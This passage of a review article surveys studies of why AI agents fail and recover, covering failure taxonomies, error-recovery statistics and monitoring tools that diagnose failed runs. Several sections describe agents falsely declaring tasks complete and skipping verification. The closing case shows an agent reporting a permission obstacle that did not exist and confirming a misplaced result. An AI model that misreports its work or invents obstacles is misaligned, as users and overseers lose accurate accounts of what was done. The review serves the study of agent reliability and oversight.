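- Step limit (9.1%): the agent ran out of steps.

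Navigation was a much larger problem in *GTA* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026). The study generated tasks that require information from at least two pages, such as finding the combined price of two pairs of football boots and identifying the pair with the higher customer rating. Its agents used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, in two scaffolds. In a sample of 100 failed tasks, 90% of the agents' attempts did not reach all the required pages, 40% stopped early, and 40% relied too heavily on the site's search box.

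These shares add up to 170% because one run could receive several labels. At least 30 of the 100 runs must have both missed a page and stopped early. The shares don't show whether the agent in those runs stopped because it could not find the second page or missed the second page because it stopped.

WebNavigator's software handled most of the navigation, and Huang and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that depend on navigation, so the gap between 12.4% and 90% doesn't measure how well Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o navigate. WebNavigator's developers also gave each failure only one label.

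In *WEBXSKILL*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 a library of short web procedures, such as searching a shop for a product, that software could carry out in a single call. The agent passed 69.5% of 154 WebArena tasks and failed 47. The largest of six failure categories was wrong answer extraction, in which the agent completed the workflow correctly but reported the wrong answer. This resembles WebNavigator's execution failures, and in both systems software handled part of the site navigation.

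The same failures can also be classified by the part the library played. In 38% of them, a library procedure ran successfully but the agent went wrong afterwards. In another 36%, the agent used no procedure at all. A developer who saw only the first classification might try to improve how the agent reads a page without investigating why it often ignores the library.

Some errors in these runs did little harm. On WebArena's content-management site, only 52% of the procedures ran without an error. The most common error was a failed final click meant to close a menu, and the agent still completed 80% of the affected tasks.

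The main cause of failure can differ between studies of the same benchmark. Two studies each examined 100 runs on the live websites of Online-Mind2Web. *BrowserForge* (2026) labels 71% of a small, four-billion-parameter model's runs as unproductive repetition, such as repeatedly clicking the same thing or going back. Only 9% met an access block. In *OpenWebRL* (2026), pages that did not load, access restrictions and CAPTCHAs together made up the largest group of failures. The OpenWebRL runs did not use a browser service designed to avoid such blocks. The samples also differ because only BrowserForge's included successful runs.

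Loops are especially hard to classify because they often result from another error. In *WEBSIGHT*, Bhathal and Gupta (2025) examined 16 failures of an agent that worked only from screenshots. In 15 of them, the agent looped until it ran out of time. They traced seven of these loops to the component that chose the next step, five to the planner and three to the component that carried out the clicks.

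Suppose an agent misreads a small icon and keeps clicking beside it until it runs out of steps. Bhathal and Gupta would attribute the failure to the clicking component. The run would probably be labelled as repetition under BrowserForge's scheme and as a step-limit failure under WebNavigator's. Gan and colleagues would look for the first click that materially reduced the chance of success. All four labels could be accurate, but it would make no sense to add up the labels' shares of failures across studies.

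The best evidence that the scaffold affects the share of failures in each category comes from a comparison that kept the tasks and categories the same. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) altered seven self-hosted websites in ways that a competent user could work around. They sorted 3,037 failed runs by nine agents into six failure modes in three classes. In a belief failure, the agent declares the run finished although a required change is missing. In an action failure, the run ends without such a declaration, for example after the agent repeats an action without progress. In overreach, the agent makes the required changes but usually also alters something it should have left alone.

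Six of the agents read pages mainly as text. They used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini. Three other agents used Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in a different scaffold and saw only screenshots. Belief failures made up 75% of failures among the text-based agents, while action failures made up 57% among the screenshot agents. The text-based group included the same three models, so the scaffold and the form of the page probably explain much of the difference.

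The altered websites may have inflated the number of belief failures, but they cannot explain most of the 75%. In about one-sixth of the text-based agents' runs, the site returned a false sign of success for a change it had not made, and these runs account for only about one-sixth of the failures. The name "belief failure" is less reliable than the count, because the class also includes agents that give up and end the run without claiming success.

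### Failures caused by the test

Some runs counted as failures should have counted as successes, or had no fair chance of passing. Faulty reference answers and site problems accounted for 19.8% of WebNavigator's failures. Gan and colleagues reviewed the runs that WebArena's automatic checker had rejected and found 47, across four settings, in which GPT-5.5 had done what the user asked. The checker rejected some correct answers because of their format and missed some successful changes to a site. These 47 runs made up 15.5% to 24.6% of the successes after correction, depending on the setting. Gan and colleagues did not review the runs that the checker had accepted, so their correction could only raise the success rate.

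Automatically generated tasks have a similar problem. People checked 100 of Huang and colleagues' tasks against the source pages and confirmed the reference answer for 87 of them. Some of the 100 failures in the error analysis may therefore have involved a wrong reference answer. These mistakes don't show how an agent fails, but researchers include them in the totals they use to calculate each cause's share of failures.

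### How often and how fast agents recover

Categorising failed runs gives little information about the errors that agents repair. Duan and colleagues labelled both repaired and unrepaired errors in ReInBench, a dataset they published in October 2026. It contains 1,403 errors in 1,259 runs, and the agents recovered from 725 of these errors. The desktop runs come from OSWorld-Verified, and the web runs come from Online-Mind2Web, where GPT-5 worked in the SeeAct scaffold in August 2025.

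| Model and setting | Runs | Errors | Recovered | Share recovered | Unresolved errors per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, desktop | 304 | 588 | 268 | 45.6% | 1.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, desktop | 339 | 343 | 226 | 65.9% | 0.35 |
| Kimi K2.5, desktop | 343 | 271 | 165 | 60.9% | 0.31 |
| GPT-5, web | 273 | 201 | 66 | 32.8% | 0.49 |

Across the three desktop models, the recovery rate was 54.8%. Sonnet 4.5 recovered from a larger share of its errors than Kimi K2.5 did, but it made more errors per run, so it left slightly more unresolved.

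Two language models, GPT-6.1-sol and GLM-5.3-Flash, labelled the runs independently. Three researchers then checked every label and reviewed a run again together when the two models had disagreed. The researchers could see the models' labels, which may have drawn them toward the same answers.

Most successful recoveries were quick, with a median of two steps from error to recovery on desktop tasks and three on web tasks. Agents that visibly recognised an error usually did so after about one step. On desktop tasks, 73.3% of these recognised errors were gone within two further steps. A few recoveries took much longer, up to 78 steps on desktop tasks and 48 on web tasks.

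These times cover only errors the agent recovered from, so they do not show how long a user should wait before stepping in. For example, if half of all errors disappear within three steps and the other half never do, the recorded times will all be short. An error still present after ten steps may have a poor chance of recovery.

Recognising an error does not guarantee a repair either. Of the 725 recoveries, 553 included a visible point of recognition, but that figure excludes errors that an agent noticed but could not fix. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) reports such cases among six agents that resumed from states their own earlier failures had produced, at various distances after the original error. GPT-5.5 did best, completing 25.5% of tasks in at least one of three attempts, while Claude Opus 4.8 reached at most 7.7%. Averaged across the agents, runs in which the agent recognised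 the inherited error passed 15.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% for runs in which it did not.

These results are compatible with ReInBench's much higher desktop rate. ReInBench counts the repair of any local error, including a misplaced click that the agent corrects immediately. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* starts only from runs that went on to fail and requires the agent to complete the whole task.

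### Whether recovery is really harder on the web

The difference between 54.8% and 32.8% is too large to be just sampling noise. With 201 web errors, the margin of error is about six or seven percentage points, or somewhat more if errors in the same run tend to have the same outcome. But the two groups also differ in their models, scaffolds and tasks, and some of the OSWorld tasks take place in a browser too. GPT-5's web runs may have a low recovery rate because of SeeAct, the live sites or the choice of tasks.

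The records also differ. Annotators had before-and-after screenshots for the desktop runs, but only the agent's output, action feedback and some details of the selected elements for the web runs. If an agent corrected a field and the text did not confirm the correction, the annotators could not count it as a recovery. They would also have missed errors visible only in a screenshot. Missed recoveries would lower the measured recovery rate, but missed errors could raise or lower it, depending on whether the agent repaired them.

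*AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) compares agents' routes through WebArena tasks with a human's route. One agent returned to the human's route after about 36% of its departures, and another after 31%. These rates are close to ReInBench's 32.8%, but the similarity may be a coincidence because the two measure different things. Leaving a human's route is not always an error, since a site may offer several ways to reach the same page.

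Comparisons between the desktop models are better supported because they use the same tasks. On tasks where all three models made errors, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 43.8% of its errors, Kimi K2.5 from 52.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 64.4%. The errors themselves differed, so one model may have made errors that were easier to repair.

The models also recovered on different tasks. Duan and colleagues found that, among tasks where at least one of the three models resolved all of its errors, all three did so on only 7.8% and just one did so on 52.9%. Whether an agent recovers therefore seems to depend on more than the task. Repeated runs of the same model would show how much of this variation is due to chance.

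### Whether one recovery helps with the next

Duan and colleagues asked whether agents recover more easily from an error if they have already recovered from an earlier one. They found 613 pairs in which the second error began after the agent had recovered from the first. The agent recovered from the second error in 76.0% of pairs when both errors were of the same type, and in 47.5% when the types differed. Among pairs where the agent recovered both times, the second recovery took no more steps than the first in 79.4% of same-type pairs and 52.5% of different-type pairs.

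They suggest agents may reuse a repair that worked the first time. This is plausible because the earlier error and its repair are usually still in the record that the model reads. For example, an agent that once typed a city into the wrong field and fixed it may clear the field and select another if it makes the same mistake again.

But the same result could appear without any learning. Suppose half of an agent's error types are easy, with a 90% chance of recovery each time, and half are hard, with a 20% chance. Overall, the agent recovers from 55% of errors. The comparison includes only pairs in which it recovered from the first error, and most of those involve easy types. For a second error of the same type, the chance of recovery is

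(0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.2²) / 0.55 ≈ 0.77

The rate for a second error of an unrelated type is still 0.55. This invented agent learns nothing, yet its rate for a second error of the same type is almost exactly the 76.0% in ReInBench.

A few runs could also have a large influence, because a run with five recovered errors of the same type contributes ten pairs, while a run with two contributes one. An agent that keeps making the same error has not learned to avoid it, even if it repairs the error each time.

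An experiment could test whether agents learn from an earlier recovery or whether some types of error are just easy to recover from. Researchers could copy a run just before the second error of a given type, remove the first error and its repair from the record in half of the copies, and let all the copies continue. If the agents with the full record recovered more often from the next error of that type, the earlier recovery would have helped them.

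### Recovery and task completion

Recovering from only some errors did not improve an agent's chance of completing the task. Among 727 runs with at least one error, agents completed the task in 60.0% of runs where they recovered from every error, 18.0% where they recovered from some, and 20.6% where they recovered from none. A single unresolved error may be enough to prevent completion.

The three groups are not directly comparable, however. A run needs at least two errors to count as a partial recovery, while a run with no recovery may contain only one. Easier tasks may also produce fewer errors and make those errors simpler to repair. Duan and colleagues did not control for task difficulty, so their comparison does not show that repairing the last error would raise an agent's chance of success from 18% to 60%.

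The agent completed the task in about one-fifth of the runs with no recovery, so some of the labelled errors did not prevent success. It failed in 40% of the runs with complete recovery, possibly because the annotators missed other errors or the automatic check rejected a correct result.

### Predicting which errors will resolve themselves

If agents repair about half of their errors, a monitor that interrupts after every error will often interfere with a recovery already under way. Duan and colleagues built ReCoF to predict, when an error occurs, whether the agent will recover. Its inputs are the task's goal and up to five recent steps, including any screenshots.

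ReCoF combines two kinds of evidence. First, a set of classifiers trained on past errors gives scores pⱼ, where a higher score means that the error is more likely to remain unresolved. Second, the language model GLM-5.3-Flash reads the recent steps and gives a verdict a, which is 1 if it expects no recovery and 0 if it expects one. A logistic model then combines the scores and the verdict. The weight that it gives to classifier j depends on the verdict:

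wⱼ(a) = uⱼ + (2a − 1)vⱼ

If uⱼ is 1.0 and vⱼ is 0.4, the classifier's score has a weight of 1.4 when the language model predicts no recovery and 0.6 when it predicts recovery. The logistic model learns u and v from past outcomes, so it can also give a classifier less weight when the language model predicts no recovery.

Duan and colleagues tested ReCoF on 238 desktop errors from tasks not used in its training. The main measure was macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for recovered and unresolved errors. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where precision P is the share of predictions of a given outcome that are right, and recall R is the share of cases with that outcome that the method finds. The published percentages imply the counts in the second column.

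| Model | Test errors (unresolved) | Macro-F1, best other method | Macro-F1, ReCoF | Unresolved errors found by ReCoF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 120 (53) | 68.8% | 73.5% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 (23) | 72.9% | 74.2% | 64% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 55 (18) | 61.7% | 73.0% | 59% |

The gain for Sonnet 4.5 is smaller than the variation between ReCoF's repeated training runs, so it may not be real. The gain for Kimi is larger but is based on only 18 unresolved errors. A method that always predicted recovery would classify 67% of Kimi's errors correctly, compared with 77% for ReCoF.

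When ReCoF predicted that an error would remain unresolved, it was right about 70% of the time. If a scaffold intervened after every such prediction, roughly three in ten interventions would interrupt a successful recovery, and the scaffold would still miss between a quarter and two-fifths of the errors that needed help. Duan and colleagues also gave ReCoF the location of each error. In ordinary use, another program would have to detect the error first, and its mistakes would add to ReCoF's.

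The study did not intervene in any runs or test ReCoF on web tasks. It shows that the steps around an error contain some information about whether a desktop agent will recover, but not that acting on the prediction would help agents complete more tasks. The prediction also doesn't account for the harm an error could do before the agent corrects it. An agent that has entered the wrong delivery address may be likely to notice, but a scaffold might still need to interrupt it before it places the order.

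## Taxonomies meant for every kind of agent, and how well failures can be diagnosed with them

Zhao and colleagues developed their nine causes from terminal runs, and Gan and colleagues their 16 categories from web runs. Other researchers have tried to list failure modes that apply to many kinds of agents, and have tested whether a language model can use such a list to identify what went wrong in a run and at which step.

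### MAST, a list of 14 modes

Many later studies build on MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, derived it from more than 150 runs of five multi-agent systems, with over 30 runs from each. Three of the systems write software. ChatDev and MetaGPT imitate a software company, and HyperAgent fixes issues from SWE-bench. The other two were AppWorld, whose agents operate services such as email and music, and AG2, which worked on maths problems.

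They built the list by open coding, as Barke and colleagues did, and each annotator spent over 20 hours on it. Three annotators then checked whether they could apply the list the same way. On the first five runs, their kappa was only 0.24. They rewrote, split, merged and deleted modes, and tried again. After three rounds, covering 15 runs and about ten hours of discussion, they reported a kappa of 0.88.

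| Group | Mode | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Disobey task specification | Ignores an explicit instruction |
| | Disobey role specification | Acts outside its assigned role |
| | Step repetition | Repeats earlier steps |
| | Loss of conversation history | Loses earlier context |
| | Unaware of termination conditions | Does not recognise when to stop |
| Coordination between agents | Conversation reset | Restarts the conversation without good reason |
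| | Fail to ask for clarification | Proceeds although something is ambiguous |
| | Task derailment | Drifts away from the assigned task |
| | Information withholding | Does not pass on relevant information |
| | Ignored other agent's input | Disregards what another agent reported |
| | Reasoning-action mismatch | Reasons towards one action and takes another |
| Verification | Premature termination | Stops before the task is done |
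| | No or incomplete verification | Skips a check or checks too little |
| | Incorrect verification | Approves a wrong result |

Most of the runs came from coding systems, but MAST's failure modes describe how agents organise their work and barely mention programming. MAST has no specific mode for the failures that Mehtiyev and Assunção found on SWE-bench, where agents opened the right file but changed the wrong part of it.

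The coding systems failed most of their tasks. With GPT-4o and Claude 3 models from 2024, HyperAgent completed 25%, ChatDev 33% and MetaGPT 40%, though HyperAgent was tested on different tasks from the other two. Across all the systems, design problems made up 42% of the labels, coordination problems 37% and verification problems 21%. Another diagram in the same April 2025 edition of the study puts verification at 31%, so the exact shares are not reliable.

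To label more runs, Cemri and colleagues gave the definitions to o1, a reasoning model from OpenAI. Its labels matched the experts' 94% of the time, with a kappa of 0.77. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is more informative here because most modes are absent from most runs. If a run contains three of the 14 modes, marking every mode "absent" would be right 79% of the time.

### MAST applied to IT automation

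Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026) later used MAST to label 310 runs in which agents using three models investigated faults in online services (*IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail Using IT-Bench and MAST*). They measured success by recall, roughly the share of the correct causes that an agent's answer included. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) used MAST on runs of the same three models and compared how often incorrect verification appeared in failed and successful runs.

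| Model | Mean recall | Modes per failed run | Incorrect verification, failed runs | Incorrect verification, successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75.5% | 2.6 | 66% | 14% |
| Kimi K2 | 28.6% | 4.7 | 83% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.4% | 5.3 | 94% | 50% |

Sebin and colleagues conclude that GPT-OSS-120B has cascading failures, in which one early mismatch between reasoning and action leads to several other failures. The count of 5.3 modes does not establish this, because five unrelated errors would give the same count as a chain of five. MAST labels apply to a whole run, not to individual steps, so they cannot show which problem came first or whether one caused another.

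The comparison with successful runs is more useful. Sebin and colleagues call some failure modes fatal and others recoverable, according to how strongly each is associated with failure, but they put incorrect verification in both groups. This may be because, as the table shows, the mode is much more common in failed runs but also appears in half of GPT-OSS-120B's successful ones, so "fatal" can't mean that every run with the mode fails.

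Step repetition appeared in over 90% of Kimi K2's successful runs. Repeating a step can be normal work, as when an agent or an engineer queries the same metric several times to see whether a service has stabilised. The label describes a pattern of behaviour, and somebody still has to decide whether it did any harm in that run.

MAST also assumes a particular way of organising agents. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies teams in which each agent has private information and its own context, and adds failure modes that have no equivalent in MAST, such as an agent never discovering that another agent has a needed capability.

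### AgentRx, which labels one step per run

Barke and colleagues give each failed run a single label, whereas MAST allows several. The label applies to the run's critical step, which is the earliest error from which the agent did not recover. Their nine categories come from three settings: τ-bench, where an agent based on GPT-4o serves a simulated shop customer; Flash, which diagnoses recurring incidents in cloud services; and Magentic-One, which handles open-ended web and file tasks. The "other" column covers the 45 test runs from the MAST and Who&When collections.

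| Category | Meaning | τ-bench | Flash | Magentic-One | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction or plan adherence | Departs from a correct plan or a rule | 21% | 24% | 18% | 33% |
| Invention of information | Adds, changes or omits facts without grounds | 3% | 10% | 9% | 18% |
| Invalid invocation | Calls a tool with malformed or missing inputs | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Misinterpretation of output | Misreads a tool's result | 21% | 33% | 34% | 33% |
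| Intent–plan misalignment | Misunderstands the goal and plans wrongly | 15% | 0% | 9% | 7% |
| Under-specified intent | Lacks information needed to finish | 33% | 19% | 0% | 0% |
| Intent not supported | Has no tool for the request | 5% | 0% | 7% | 2% |
| Guardrails triggered | Is blocked by a safety policy or access limit | 0% | 0% | 20% | 2% |
| System failure | Cannot reach a tool or service | 3% | 14% | 2% | 0% |

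A checklist of yes/no questions helps to decide between categories. One question is whether the plan was correct, which helps separate a failure to follow the plan from a misunderstanding of the goal. If a customer wants to exchange a shirt, an agent that planned an exchange but issued a refund did not follow its plan, while an agent that planned a refund misunderstood the goal.

Barke and colleagues also built a diagnostic tool, AgentRx, which uses GPT-5 by default. It converts each log to a common format and then writes constraints, meaning conditions that a correct run should satisfy. Some come from the tools' specifications and any written policy, and others from what has happened in the run so far. Each constraint C has a guard G, which determines whether it applies at step k, and an assertion Φ, which tests it:

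- If G_C(k) = 0, the tool skips the constraint.
- If G_C(k) = 1, the tool evaluates Φ_C(k) as satisfied or violated and records the evidence.

In one run, the agent looked up a product and told the customer that 11 T-shirt options were available. AgentRx generated a constraint that counted the available options in the shop's data, and the count did not match the agent's number. Ordinary code can check a constraint like this, while a language model checks those that depend on meaning. A judge model then reads the run along with the list of violations, the checklist or both, and identifies the critical step and its category.

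The table compares AgentRx with a plain judge, which is the same model without the violations or checklist. The AgentRx figures are the best that Barke and colleagues reported for each measure.

| Setting | Median steps | Exact step, plain judge | Exact step, AgentRx | Category, plain judge | Category, AgentRx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench | 36 | 29.9% | 42.7% | 30.8% | 47.0% |
| Flash | 3 | 80.2% | 82.5% | 58.7% | 65.9% |
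| Magentic-One | 33 | 32.6% | 36.4% | 35.6% | 46.2% |
| Other | 10 | 51.9% | 61.5% | 46.7% | 59.3% |

These gains are somewhat overstated. In the first three settings, the best step score and the best category score come from different configurations of the tool, so a developer could not get both at once. Barke and colleagues also compared the configurations on the same runs they used for the final scores, which tends to inflate the best configuration's score.

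The constraint violations help the judge identify some categories of failure but not others. On τ-bench, they raised its accuracy on intent–plan misalignment from 6% to 61%. In the same comparison, the judge never correctly identified under-specified intent, with or without the violations, although this was the correct label for 13 of the 39 runs. This may be because missing information doesn't always break a rule that a constraint could express.

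Barke and colleagues also ran AgentRx on 1,022 runs from the MAST collection. In 7.6% of them, it assigned a category that MAST lacks, such as a system failure or an invalid tool call. That figure is only an estimate, because AgentRx gets the category right about half the time in most settings.

### Ten modes, each with its own check

In *Diagnosing with Insights*, Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026) sort failures by where they appear in a run. Their ten failure modes draw on earlier taxonomies, including MAST, and on their own reading of failed runs.

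| Dimension | Modes |
|---|---|
| Reasoning | Uses the wrong context; does not follow instructions; lacks essential information; overlooks information in the history |
| Control flow | Continues after the task is complete; stops too early; repeats steps without reason |
| Action | Takes an action that contradicts its reasoning; calls a tool incorrectly; meets an error while a tool is running |

The scheme separates failures where the model never received the information from failures where it overlooked information in its history. The two can look alike in the final answer but need different fixes. The scaffold has to supply more information in the first case, but may already supply too much in the second.

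Bi and colleagues turned every mode into a "neural invariant", a condition that should hold throughout a run and that a language model checks. For a mismatch between reasoning and action, the condition fails if

there is a step t for which aligned(purposeₜ₋₁, actionₜ) is false

Here, "aligned" is a prompt that asks a model whether the action fits the purpose stated in the previous step. Their tool, AgentScope, first rewrites the run as a graph of linked steps. It then runs the ten kinds of check separately and keeps every suspected failure with its evidence. After all the checks, it chooses the failure that best explains the bad outcome.

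To test AgentScope, they built a dataset called AgentErrata. They took successful agent runs, inserted one of the ten failures into each, and kept the 303 in which the task then failed. Because they had inserted the failures themselves, they knew which step and failure mode a diagnosis should identify. With three models, AgentScope found the exact step in 28–35% of runs and the mode in 42–46%. A plain judge using GPT-4o or GPT-5.1 found the step in at most 4% and the mode in at most 21%.

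The score for modes is lenient because it counts a prediction as correct if any of the modes the tool lists is right. Also, every failure inserted for the test belongs to one of the ten modes AgentScope checks for, but real failures may not.

### Who&When and TRAIL

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Who&When, a harder test that uses 184 failed runs by 127 multi-agent systems, where the failures arose naturally. For each run, a diagnostic method must name the agent responsible and the step where it made the decisive error. An algorithm assembled most of the teams from GPT-4o agents, one per question, and the remaining runs come from Magentic-One.

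Their definition of a decisive error is counterfactual. Let Z(τ) be 1 if run τ failed and 0 if it succeeded. Take a mistake by agent i at step t, replace it with a correct action, and call the resulting run τ⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾. The mistake is decisive if

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾) = 0

If several mistakes qualify, the earliest gets the label. The annotators read the logs to judge which mistakes qualified. Because the definition assumes that the agents act correctly after the replaced step, early mistakes are likely to qualify, even ones the agents later repaired. Barke and colleagues found a case where the Who&When label marks an error from which Magentic-One recovered by switching from its web agent to its file agent. The run became unrecoverable only later, when the system invented a file path.

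Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of using a model as the judge. The model read the whole log at once, read one step at a time until it saw a mistake, or repeatedly chose the half of the log that it judged to contain the mistake. The best results at publication were 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step. On the Magentic-One runs alone, the best step score was 8.8%. Naming the agent is easier than it sounds because some agents appear much more often in the labels than others, and Bi and colleagues point out that guessing a frequent one can score well.

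Bi and colleagues later repeated the step test with newer models. The scores below are for identifying the exact step, and the judge had the correct answer to the original question.

| Model | Method | Algorithm-built teams (126 runs) | Magentic-One (58 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | One step at a time | 23.0% | 15.5% |
| GPT-4o | AgentScope | 31.8% | 25.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | One step at a time | 26.2% | 20.7% |
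| GPT-5.1 | AgentScope | 25.4% | 22.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | One step at a time | 36.5% | 17.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | AgentScope | 38.1% | 24.1% |

The best score for the algorithm-built teams is 38.1%, only two runs better than the 36.5% DeepSeek V3.2 reached with Zhang and colleagues' simple method. AgentScope made a larger difference with GPT-4o, but GPT-5.1 gained almost nothing from it. Bi and colleagues inspected GPT-5.1's answers and found that many named a later step in the same chain of errors, which may explain the small gain.

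AgentScope reaches 77.8% on the algorithm-built teams if an answer may be up to three steps off. That tolerance covers a window of seven steps, so in a ten-step run a guess near the middle would usually count as correct.

*TRAIL* tests whether a method can find multiple errors in a run, rather than a single decisive one. Its annotators marked 841 errors in 148 runs on software engineering and information retrieval tasks, an average of 5.7 per run, and sorted them into reasoning, planning and execution errors. The best model at publication, a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 11% accuracy. This result isn't comparable with the 14.2% for Who&When, because a method can find the decisive error and still miss the other four or five.

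### Why the step is harder to find than the type

A correct guess is more likely among nine categories than among 36 steps. On Barke and colleagues' Magentic-One runs, always answering "misinterpretation of output" would give the right category 34% of the time, and AgentRx reached 46%. A random guess at the step in a run of 33 steps would be right about 3% of the time, and AgentRx reached 36%. AgentRx therefore improved on guessing more for the step than for the category. The step was also no harder to identify than the category in the short runs on Flash, where the median run has three steps. AgentRx scored 82.5% for the step and 65.9% for the category on those runs.

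In a long run, a judge can often recognise the type of failure from its effects, such as a final answer that contradicts a search result. Finding the step that caused the failure is harder, because the judge has to trace the false belief back to where it began and then decide whether the agents could still have recovered afterwards. Some of the evidence may also be missing from the log. Zhang and colleagues' annotators sometimes had to visit the websites an agent had used to see whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it.

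Researchers also disagree about which step a diagnosis should identify. Suppose an agent misreads a date at step 5, books the wrong flight at step 12, and approves the booking at step 20. Who&When would probably mark step 5. AgentRx would mark step 5 or step 12, depending on whether the agent could still have noticed the misreading before booking the flight. AgentScope looks for the error with the greatest effect on the outcome, which might be step 12 or step 20. A tool that scores badly under one definition may therefore have correctly identified the step that another definition calls for.

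### Agreement within a team and between teams

These accuracy scores treat the human labels as correct, so the labels' reliability matters. For both MAST and AgentRx, the high kappas measure agreement among annotators within a single project. Between rounds, the same three MAST annotators discussed every disagreement. Some of the rise in kappa from 0.24 must come from clearer written definitions, but some may come from unwritten habits the three developed together, which a new team would not have.

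Cemri and colleagues tested MAST on two systems they had kept out of its development and reported a kappa of 0.79. This is good evidence that the definitions can be applied consistently to new runs, but not that people outside the team would apply them the same way. Researchers could test this by giving the written guidelines and a set of unlabelled runs to a team that had no part in writing the guidelines, and computing kappa between the two teams' labels.

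Labelling the decisive step seems to be even harder. Zhang and colleagues' three experts spent a total of 84 hours labelling Who&When, about 27 minutes per run, and were unsure of 15–30% of their labels. They discussed the uncertain ones until they all agreed, but that does not show that three other experts would have chosen the same labels.

Language models also disagree about why an agent failed. *MAESTRO* (2026) gave several judge models the same final answers, correct answers and definitions of failure, and the models assigned different causes. Two studies that use the same taxonomy with different judges may therefore report different shares for each cause, even if their agents fail in the same ways.

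### What a wrong diagnosis does to a repair

In one Magentic-One run, the orchestrator planned its next steps as if it had downloaded a PDF, but it had not. At step 51 a content filter blocked a request, and the system gave an unsupported final answer. AgentRx attributed the failure to the filter. A developer who trusted that diagnosis might loosen the filter or reword the request, but the agent would still lack the document. A check that the file existed would have addressed the cause. Zhao and colleagues found that coding agents waste many steps in the same way when they misdiagnose their own runs.

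A diagnosis that identifies the right type of failure but the wrong step can still hinder recovery. If a scaffold restores the state from just before the diagnosed step, picking too late a step leaves the original error in place, while picking too early a step discards correct work.

Sebin and colleagues recommend different repairs for different models based on their MAST labels. For Gemini 3 Flash, they would require outside evidence, such as a cleared alert, before the agent can finish. For Kimi K2, they would use ordinary code to control when the agent stops. Both repairs are sensible, but the researchers did not report testing either on the IT agents. They cite earlier work on MAST in which changes to prompts improved performance by up to about 15.6%, and structural changes, such as adding an agent to summarise progress, improved it by up to 53%.

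Some failures come from the scaffold, and labelling them as model errors hides the cause. *UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) moved seven benchmarks to one common scaffold and used language models to sort the failures under a single taxonomy. On a set of database tasks, the score of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early model, rose from 36.7% to 63.3%. The paper's analysis of the runs suggests that most of the gain came from replacing a text format for actions with structured tool calls, which the software could parse more reliably. A developer using the original scaffold could have labelled those failures as invalid tool calls and tried to train or replace the model, when changing the format was enough.

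## Why there is no single taxonomy for the field

### An attempt to merge the lists

By 2026 researchers had published so many lists of agent failures that others began to combine them. Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, collected 27 papers from 2023 to 2026, covering 19 benchmarks. They wrote down every error category that the papers named, more than sixty in all, and grouped the ones that seemed to overlap until six clusters remained:

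- Wrong tool calls, or wrong inputs to tools
- Plans that fail to satisfy several constraints at once
- Performance that declines over long tasks
- Poor coordination between agents
- Unsafe actions, including those that an attacker provokes
- Benchmark scores that do not measure what they claim to measure

The paper describes itself as a narrative synthesis, based on judgement rather than the registered protocol of a systematic review. It also acknowledges that another team might draw the boundaries differently.

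Their main evidence for the six clusters is that several earlier taxonomies independently arrived at similar divisions. The match is looser than they suggest. They say MAST's three groups correspond closely to the clusters for coordination and for measurement. But MAST's verification group covers agents that skip or botch checks on their own work, while the measurement cluster covers flawed benchmarks.

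Merging categories also removes detail that a developer would need. One merged theme combines calls to functions that do not exist with calls made the wrong number of times. A scaffold could prevent the first problem by rejecting unknown function names, but that would not prevent the second.

Several of the synthesis's progress figures are out of date. It gives 61.7% as the best result on WebArena, which WebNavigator has since passed with a 2025 model. Its figures on task length come from METR, which measures how long a task AI agents can complete. In those figures, agents succeed less than 10% of the time on tasks that take people more than about four hours, and the length they can manage doubles every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) estimated that the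 task length at which Claude Mythos Preview succeeds half the time was at least 16 hours of human work. The synthesis also reports scores of 50–60% or more on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that Epoch AI now rates as flawed (*SWE-bench Verified*, September 2026).

### One run under five taxonomies

One run shows why the lists are hard to merge. Zhao and colleagues print its log. Gemini 2.5 Pro, in the MiniSWE scaffold, had to create a folder at `/srv/shared` and set rules for who could use it.

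At step 1, the agent tried to create the folder `/srv/shared` with `sudo`, a program that runs a command with administrator rights. The shell returned `sudo: not found`, which means only that the program was not installed. At step 2, the agent wrote that it seemed to lack sudo privileges. It then ran a line that created the folder without `sudo` but used `sudo` to add a user group, and got the same error. At step 3, it concluded that it lacked permission to create `/srv/shared` and turned to a folder under `/tmp`. By step 10, it had built the folder inside its own home directory and applied the access rules there. It finished by confirming that the rules were in place, but did not check that the folder was in the right location.

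The agent almost certainly had permission all along. At step 2, it joined its two commands with `&&`, which runs the second command only if the first succeeds. The shell looked for `sudo`, so the first command must already have created `/srv/shared`. The final check also showed that the agent's home directory was `/root`, which normally belongs to the administrator account.

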